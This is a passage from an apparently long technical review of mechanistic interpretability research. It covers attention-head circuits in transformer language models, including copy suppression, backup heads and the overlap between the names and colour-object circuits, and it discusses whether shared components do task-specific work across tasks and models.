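Other work supports the split. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also finds that the positional account is accurate at the edges of a list but much less accurate in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order and word identity into different subspaces of the vectors that attention heads compare.

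#### When the pairing changes

The text can also change a pairing after stating it. Suppose box R holds a rabbit and box S holds a sock, and the text then says to swap their contents. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that the model mostly leaves its original record in place and applies the swap when it reaches the question. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise concludes that models gather the relevant context when they need it instead of tracking every change.

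This step differs among the four models that Oh and Demberg studied. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from an earlier one. In the Gemma models, the binding information appears in both the query and the key, while in the Llama models it is mainly in the key.

### Suppression

"Suppression" covers two different operations. Some heads stop other heads from attending to a token, and some lower a token's logit directly.

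*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found the first kind in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that changes the queries of later heads, so that the later heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". These four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal mainly reduces attention to the name in the first or second position, depending on where "John" first appears. *MIB* (2025) reports that a formula weighting this position signal at 2.31 and the name's identity at 0.99 best predicts the model's preference.

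"Position" is a misleading description of this signal, which depends largely on which side of "and" the repeated name was on. Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations that carry the signal with activations from altered prompts. When they changed all the names and added text in two places, they disrupted the names' absolute and relative positions but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the effect. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. A researcher who used only the standard sentences could easily have mistaken this dependence on "and" for a general sense of position.

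There is better evidence that copy suppression, the kind that lowers logits, is general. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict "war". This corresponds to a negative u · (Wx) in the formula for copying. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attended to the token, that token's logit would be among the ten it lowered most.

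McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does apart from this, and what remained still reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. Earlier researchers had found heads of this type in two narrower settings and called them "negative name mover heads" and "anti-induction heads". One description now covers both, but it is still incomplete because it doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

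Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If researchers remove the head that copies a word, the suppressing heads have nothing left to suppress, so they push less against the answer, which partly compensates for the removal. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation in the Mary-and-John task to this effect.

A suppressing head can also work outside the exact network it developed in. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin copied the weights of a head that suppresses "John" at the end of training into the early version of the model that prefers "John". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same experiment closed 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger models. The head performs a useful function in the early model, but much of the improvement during training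 came from other changes.

Heads with the same label can be wired differently. In a small transformer that sorts lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. Unlike head 10.7, it can't detect what the copying head has written, so it can't correct that head's mistakes in the same way.

### Heads with several roles

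Head 10.7 is unusual in having one main role. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features. They found that the ten most prominent features were closely related in only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes the strings of random-looking characters at the ends of some web addresses. Ablating head 10.2 confirmed that it matters for both tasks.

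*Successor Heads* (2023) describes another head with more than one function, which moves to the next item in a sequence, as from "First" to "Second", and also completes acronyms. One function can also involve several heads. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) found that each type of grammatical or semantic relationship frequently involves around 5 to 15 heads, some of which are involved in several relationships.

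A catalogue of features or operations can accommodate such heads, for example by listing digit copying and the completion of web addresses separately.

### Is binding one mechanism?

Binding, or retrieving whatever the text has associated with an entity, is better understood as a job than as a mechanism, because a model can do it by list position, by the entity's identity or by a pointer to the answer. A model that relies on position will tend to confuse neighbouring entries in the middle of a long list, whereas one that relies on identity has no particular reason to. A single catalogue entry for binding would obscure this difference in errors.

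Splitting the entry into three is a minor problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models, and in all ten binding tasks for the two models they tested most fully, so the extra entries are still reusable. How the mechanisms combine is a bigger problem. The weights in the formula came from fitting it to the results of a very large number of patching experiments, and nobody has derived them from descriptions of the three mechanisms. Someone with only the descriptions would know the possible answers but not which one the model would give.

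We could keep a single entry by making it abstract enough to cover induction, lookbacks and lexical binding, which all compare a query with information stored at earlier positions and then copy something from the position that matches. But this nearly describes attention heads in general, so the entry would apply almost everywhere and explain very little. A narrower entry would explain more about each case but cover fewer cases.

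*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects to collecting named heads in a growing dictionary. It proposes describing each head by the main directions in its weight matrices, which determine what the head responds to and what it passes on. This places each head in a continuous space, where heads with similar functions should be close together. The approach would suit a head that copies both tokens and concepts, since nobody would have to choose a label for it. This description wouldn't explain how much each of the three binding mechanisms contributes to an answer, because that depends on how heads interact on a particular text.

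## Two tasks that share most of their attention heads

A catalogue of heads can explain a task only if the heads keep their catalogued functions when they work together. A well-known early test compared two complete circuits. One completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The other names the colour of an object in a list. Researchers found these circuits in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which date from 2019 and are small by today's standards, so it is important to know whether the results hold in newer models.

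### Tracing one sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 similar sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a refinement of activation patching. If we patch a head in the ordinary way, the change can reach the output by any route, including through other heads. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They began with the heads that write directly to the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and continued working backwards.

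Read forwards, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads get the same information from "went", where a previous-token head has recorded that the word before was "John".
2. At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads pick up this signal from the second "John" and steer the attention of later heads away from that name.
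3. Three name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including eight backup heads and two that lower the right answer's logit. With all the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

The induction heads would normally raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", but in this circuit later heads use their output to locate the first "John". The matching step is the same as usual. A catalogue entry reading only "predicts the next token of a repeated pattern" would not cover this use.

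### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". Their behaviour in the intact model therefore doesn't make it obvious what they will do after the ablation.

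This is the kind of interaction described earlier, in which backups make the effect of a separate ablation misleadingly small. The copy-suppressing heads also compensate for the loss, but McDougall and colleagues found that the backups use a different mechanism.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors having spares. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of several sizes and families also compensate on ordinary text, though usually incompletely, so backup heads are not limited to one task.

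A backup can also become a regular part of the circuit. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small further on sentences like the one about Mary and John. After three passes through the data, head 10.10, originally a backup, acted as a name mover even with nothing ablated. Its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The extra training strengthened existing mechanisms and led more heads to perform the same functions, but it didn't introduce new kinds of mechanism.

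### The colour task

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does poorly on the colour task, which they call Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

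They first found the names circuit again in this larger model, and then traced the colour circuit by path patching. If the question is about the pencil, the two circuits compare as follows:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second "John" | Mostly the same heads respond to the second "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Three inhibition heads steer them away from "John" | Three content gatherer heads steer them towards the pencil's colour |
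| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |
| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers "John" | No head contributes much |

Content gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, especially to the name of the object, and copy information from there to the end of the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Blocking the same attention in random heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

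They then compared the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more were only in the names circuit (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three were only in the colour circuit (the content gatherers), so the overlap is 25 out of 32, or 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share only about two. The overlap is therefore not a coincidence, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility that tasks might share heads because the model needs them for any text, and this comparison doesn't rule that out.

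The seven unshared heads are also important, despite being few. The repeated word is the wrong answer in one task but leads to the right answer in the other. Someone who knew only the 25 shared heads could predict that the model would detect a repeat and copy a word, but not which word.

### Repairing the colour circuit

Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active in the colour task but spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, instead of concentrating on the wrong colours. If these heads have the same function in both tasks, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads avoid those colours.

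To test this, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Almost any method of steering a model away from wrong answers will improve its score. For instance, the negative mover head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, and correcting this head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

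The effects on other heads are more informative. In the names circuit, inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend, and they did the same here. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues measured these changes on the prompts the model had already answered correctly, so the changes don't merely reflect the corrected mistakes. Among all the unadjusted heads, those that had mattered most for writing the answer also tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

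Knowledge of one task correctly predicted what would happen to particular heads in another task when the researchers changed the input to a third group. This is better evidence than overlap because the prediction could easily have failed. It is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads keep their roles, which is the second of the four conditions. The evidence is weaker for the other shared heads, and is mostly that they attend to similar places in both tasks.

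The unaided model still fails to use its inhibition heads properly. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If so, the inhibition heads could solve the problem but don't receive the right input. A list of the model's parts wouldn't have revealed this.

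### How far the overlap extends

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they had noticed that its solution resembled the names circuit, so 78% is not an estimate of how much two tasks typically share. They contrast the colour task with the greater-than task, in which a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. MLP blocks do most of this comparison. Merullo and colleagues describe the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small as having essentially no overlap with the names circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, only three of its 18 components also appear in the names circuit, and four in the colour circuit. Naming a country's capital falls in between. Only a quarter of that circuit's components are shared, but they include four of its seven mover heads.

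The inhibition and mover heads appear in at least one more task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, followed by a shuffled version with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to repeated names. Setting these heads' outputs according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On ordinary web text, the same heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be a mistake.

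More similar tasks can share other heads. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Four heads mattered for all three, and three of these heads are central to the proposed mechanism. Head 4.4 detects items that are in order, head 7.11 carries information about them to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 attends to the last item and promotes the next one, although an MLP block seems to be mainly responsible for finding that next item. Removing any one of the four heads from the circuit reduced the logit difference by between 28% and 79%, depending on the head and the sequence. Lan and colleagues also found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. Ablating that model's heads for any of the three sequence types caused errors in at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions,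 compared with 20% to 33% for random heads. Arithmetic therefore depends on these heads, but they may not play the same role in arithmetic as in sequence continuation.

#### Larger and newer models

In larger models, two tasks can use heads with the same functions without sharing the heads themselves. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most affect the output in the names task with the ten for the colour task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least five of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL behaved as movers or negative movers on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks may use different copies of essentially the same part. A catalogue organised by function could allow for this, but the first condition as stated, that the same units recur, would fail.

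Recent results are similarly mixed. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks followed a common overall scheme, but hardly any of the most important heads or neurons served most of them. By contrast, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols. Ablating these heads also reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on questions about which of two claims had more written reports supporting it, compared with 0.8 points for random heads.

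Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, extended the repair idea to Qwen2.5-7B. Each of their tasks involves moving one or two steps forwards or backwards through a cycle, such as the weekdays or the months. They found a circuit of MLP neurons for each task, and the median overlap between circuits was 0.122, compared with 0.78 for names and colours on the same measure. They then ran the model on one task, removed the neurons in another task's circuit, and replaced their activations with ones recorded on that other task. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, activations from a matching step (two forwards in both tasks, for example) restored 0.651 more than activations from a different step. Circuits with few neurons in common can therefore carry out interchangeable operations. The low overlap may be partly misleading, though. The experiment excluded prompts on which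 removing the neurons had almost no effect, so the removed neurons had some influence on the task being run even though most of them weren't in its circuit.

Even for the names task, the mechanism may differ between models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated several types of head in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The most damaging ablation removed previous-token heads in Pythia, inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. These results are uncertain because Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. If the differences are real, researchers could still catalogue the parts of one model, but they might have to rebuild the catalogue for the next.

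### Predicting how the parts combine

A general rule for combining parts should predict what the circuit does with a new kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues tried making such a prediction. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they expected it to do worse if both names were repeated. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from under 1%. There was no such rise when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead.

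The model did worse on these prompts, as predicted, but not by as much. If it removed every repeated name and output the one that remained, it would have no name left to output, yet it still got most of these prompts right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using prompts that insert a remark such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives away the drink. The circuit they traced contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus ten new connections from the second "Mary". The circuit for prompts that mention Mary three times had another ten.

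| Prompt | Heads | Connections | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 26 | 110 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 26 | 120 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times | 26 | 130 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This is very strong evidence that the heads recur when the wording changes. But the original circuit, tested alone, did better on the new prompts than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablations used to isolate the circuit. These cut every connection into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so the heads could respond only to the wrong name, which effectively gave the circuit the answer. In the full model, some heads respond about equally to both repeated names. One previous-token head, 2.2, favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one. The three-step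 description of the circuit gives no reason to expect this.

There are some signs of a more general rule. *Talking Heads* used the model's weights to calculate how closely one head's output directions match another's input directions. For whole heads, the scores were too noisy to identify the pairs that interact. Merullo and colleagues then split each head's weight matrix into 64 simpler pieces, each with a single output direction. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 matched name mover 9.9 much better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above the average. With this method they recovered nearly all of the names circuit without running the model. However, they already knew which heads to look for, and part of the calculation doesn't work cleanly for models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that many newer models use.

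The colour repair also gives weak evidence that the effects of separate corrections combine simply. Correcting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and correcting only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%. These gains can't add in percentage points, because the total would exceed 100%. If we add them as log-odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones), the predicted accuracy with both corrections is 94.1%, close to the actual 93.7%, so the two corrections barely interact on this scale. This is only one comparison, and we chose the scale after seeing the results.

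The third condition is therefore only partly met. Merullo and colleagues could predict the result of an intervention on the colour circuit from what they knew of the names circuit, but they still had to trace the colour circuit itself by path patching, as they would have for a task with no familiar parts.

### What the circuits leave out

Three of the colour circuit's 28 heads fall outside the overlap, but even these may not be specific to the task. Merullo and colleagues note that similar heads had been found in Chinchilla, a much larger model, when it answered multiple-choice questions.

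But this figure counts only the most important attention heads. Both studies left the MLP blocks running and didn't explain what they contribute. In GPT-2 Small, removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm to the names task, but removing all of them made the task impossible. A proper test of the fourth condition would keep only the catalogued parts and measure how well the model still names colours, rather than count shared heads.

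The names circuit also doesn't fully describe the heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of circuit heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, removing a group left the circuit and the model with logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The groups they found mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation.

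GPT-2 Small's circuit for the names task may be large because the model built it from parts that it also needs elsewhere. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. A single layer with two heads and no MLP block solved it perfectly, with one head gathering information about the names and the other suppressing the wrong one. GPT-2 Small takes a longer route through duplicate detection, inhibition and copying, though this could be partly because natural sentences are harder than symbolic ones.

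## Whether shared components do task-specific work

The circuits for names and colours share 78% of their attention heads. The two tasks may share an algorithm, or the shared heads may only do general processing that the model needs for almost any text.

We can test whether the shared parts are infrastructure or carry out a shared algorithm by removing them and measuring the model's performance on many tasks. Performance should drop on nearly every task if the parts are infrastructure, but only on the tasks that use the algorithm if they carry one out. Testing two tasks that share the parts isn't enough, because performance would drop on both in either case.

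### Measuring consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

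Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the effects of all units at once, because patching every unit separately would take too long. EAP-IG takes the change in a unit's activation between two contrasting prompts and multiplies it by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that activation. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. RelP does the same multiplication with a modified gradient. They applied both methods to components (234 to 1,188 per model) and to individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

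In the main experiments, a prompt's circuit is the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Three measures follow from this:

- The reuse score is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It measures consistency, or how far the same units matter on every example.
- The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is missing, minus the average fall when another task's circuit is missing.
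- The Jaccard overlap is the number of units in both of two circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

For example, suppose task A has four prompts, and their circuits contain these MLP blocks (M) and heads (H):

| Prompt | Circuit | Share in task A's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, M2, M3, H1 | 4/4 |
| 2 | M1, M2, M3, H2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | M1, M2, H1, H3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | M1, M2, M3, H4 | 3/4 |

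M1, M2, M3 and H1 each appear at least twice, so they form task A's circuit, and the reuse score is 81%. If task B's circuit is M1, M2, M3 and H5, the two circuits share three units out of five, an overlap of 0.6. If accuracy on task A falls from 90% to 20% without A's circuit and to 25% without B's, the specificity gap is 70 − 65 = 5 points. Task A's circuit is therefore consistent but hardly specific to task A.

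### Components and neurons give opposite results

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse score | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, units set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, units set to their average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

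Component circuits are consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. On average, removing another task's component circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are fairly specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The names task is an exception, because removing its recurring neurons leaves accuracy unchanged.

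The overlaps fit this pattern. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, except those for the two halves of ARC, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP produce component circuits for the same task that overlap by only 0.23, which is less than the average overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

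Much of the component result comes from MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so any other circuit with 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22 of them, whatever its task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. Removing them all would make the model fail at almost any task, so the specificity gap could be close to zero even if every task used its own attention heads.

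Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size and type, but they can't do this for the Gemma addition circuit because it leaves only two MLP blocks to choose from. RelP's circuits are smaller, but the accuracy lost by removing them exceeds the loss from removing random components by only 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG. These experiments are strong evidence that large component circuits aren't specific, but much weaker evidence about individual heads. This problem affects the 78% overlap between names and colours less because that figure counts only heads.

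### What the shared core contains

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG task circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into a useful form, but they didn't test this.

The three heads differ in where they attend from the end of the prompt. Head L4H10 (layer 4, head 10) directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Head L9H21 divides its attention between this marker and the body of the prompt, where it gives more weight to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Head L15H18 directs 74% of its attention to the body, concentrating on the digits in the addition task, the words "true" and "false" in the logic task, and the names in the names task.

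L15H18 is hard to classify as either infrastructure or part of an algorithm. A head that fetches a task's inputs, whatever they are, is very general, but we can also describe what it does without naming a task, which makes it a good candidate for a primitive. But attention patterns don't show what information the head passes on, so we would still need to intervene on it to find out.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two circuits don't share do task-specific work, counting only components that appear in every prompt's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the unshared ones generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. But removing addition's unshared components destroyed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks, so even at this coarse level, addition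 depends on components that the other tasks can mostly do without.

A model can reuse the same components on a task without being able to do it. Across OLMo-2-1B's training checkpoints, component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Accuracy on addition, the colour question and ARC stayed near chance for most of the roughly 4 trillion training tokens. At least some of the early reuse must therefore come from processing that doesn't solve these tasks.

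### Features are only slightly more consistent than neurons

We might hope that features would combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders to find the features:

| Unit | Mean reuse score | Specificity gap (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
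| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits, but they are easier to study because they are smaller, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242.

The names task shows why low consistency can be misleading. Removing the 256 features that recur across its prompts left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

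We would expect low reuse of features across prompts even if the model used one procedure for all of them. A prompt about Mary and a prompt about Alice contain different data, so the features that represent the data must differ too. A list of recurring features would omit these, along with any general rule for how the model uses them. Low reuse therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each prompt.

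### Are coarse circuits uninformative?

These results could mean that a component circuit reveals little about the task it came from, and that researchers should use smaller units. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) test this more broadly in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They identified the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

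The neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test whether the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from a version of the problem with a different answer. They then measured the fall in accuracy on other tasks:

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
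|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 2.5% |

If tasks share algorithms rather than infrastructure, we would expect damage to be mostly limited to related tasks. Related tasks also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap, but Han and colleagues found that the overlap carries information beyond the similarity of the prompts. GPT-2, which represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from everything else but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

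This supports using smaller units, but much still has to be explained separately for each task. When two sets are the same size, a Jaccard overlap of 12.9% means that each shares only about 23% of its neurons with the other. Most of the important neurons for a task are therefore missing from the set for any one related task, although they may appear in the sets for others.

#### Testing whether one circuit can do another task

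Instead of removing a circuit, we can test whether it is enough for a different task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for ten tasks in five models. To test task B's circuit on task A, they ran the model on a task A prompt, but replaced every connection outside B's circuit with its value from a version of the prompt that has a different answer. They then calculated

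F(A, B) = (score with B's circuit − score on altered prompt) / (score on original prompt − score on altered prompt)

For example, if the original prompt scores 4, the altered prompt −4 and the run with B's circuit 2, then F is 6/8, or 0.75. The test is useful here because components that behave identically on both prompts keep working even when they lie outside B's circuit. A high score must therefore come from connections that handle the difference between the two answers.

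Circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words resembled each other and transferred to similar tasks. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words resembled each other less, even though both tasks used the same expression. The similarity between circuits depended more on the required ability than on the wording. Arithmetic circuits generally couldn't do language tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", and language circuits couldn't do arithmetic.

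Circuit size affects this test too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also do a fair amount of arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues think it contained surplus connections. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits transferred less when the researchers reduced each one to the smallest circuit that still did its own task well.

Kisako and colleagues also tested a plausible building block of arithmetic, naming the part of "6 + 2 * 5" that should be calculated first. Neither the circuit for this task nor the circuit for calculation could fully do the other's task. They suggest that the models may not calculate step by step as people do. If so, a catalogue that included "find the first operation" because people need it for arithmetic would list a step the models don't use.

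### Does reuse help models generalise?

Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading, in which shared parts let a model apply what it has learned to new problems. A true primitive would fail their specificity test because many tasks would depend on it. If this reading is right, models should do better on an unfamiliar version of a task when they use the same units as they do on the familiar version.

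de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. For each format, they found the top 1% of MLP neurons that distinguish a problem from the same problem with its plus and minus signs exchanged.

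| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 13 models, and stronger models might simply have both higher overlap and higher accuracy. The results for individual problems within each model are better evidence. In English, 12 of the 13 models were more likely to get a problem right when the digit circuit contributed more to the answer, as were 11 in Spanish and nine in Italian. The models almost always failed when the circuit contributed little, but they could still fail when it contributed a lot, so using it appears closer to necessary than sufficient for success.

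A further test on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that these neurons are more than general infrastructure. A digit circuit found from problems the model had solved predicted success in English with a correlation of 0.38, while a circuit found from problems it had failed had a correlation of −0.05. General machinery should be active in both cases, so it is unlikely to produce such a large difference, although the failed set was smaller (400 problems instead of 1,600). de Varda and colleagues caution that they can measure whether two formats use the same units but not what those units compute.

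*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) checks for generic neurons by comparing arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. For all four arithmetic operations, the overlap between formats peaks in a small core of the highest-ranked neurons, then falls as the circuits get larger. If the formats shared only a large pool of generic neurons, the overlap should keep growing. The pattern suggests a compact shared mechanism surrounded by neurons more specific to each format.

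These studies examine models after training, so they can't show that reuse causes generalisation. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Extrapolation by Association* by changing what they trained small transformers on. A model trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they also trained it on related tasks, such as subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits, it could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training it to copy the first of two long numbers didn't help, so seeing long inputs wasn't enough.

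Cai and colleagues also removed each attention head in turn at several points in training. In most of the related task pairs they examined, the two tasks depended on more similar heads when the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better between them. They found no such relationship for addition and copying. This is good evidence that reuse accompanies generalisation, but the results varied a lot between training runs, and nobody tested whether the benefit disappears when the model is forced to use separate heads for the two tasks.

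### Different circuits for the same computation

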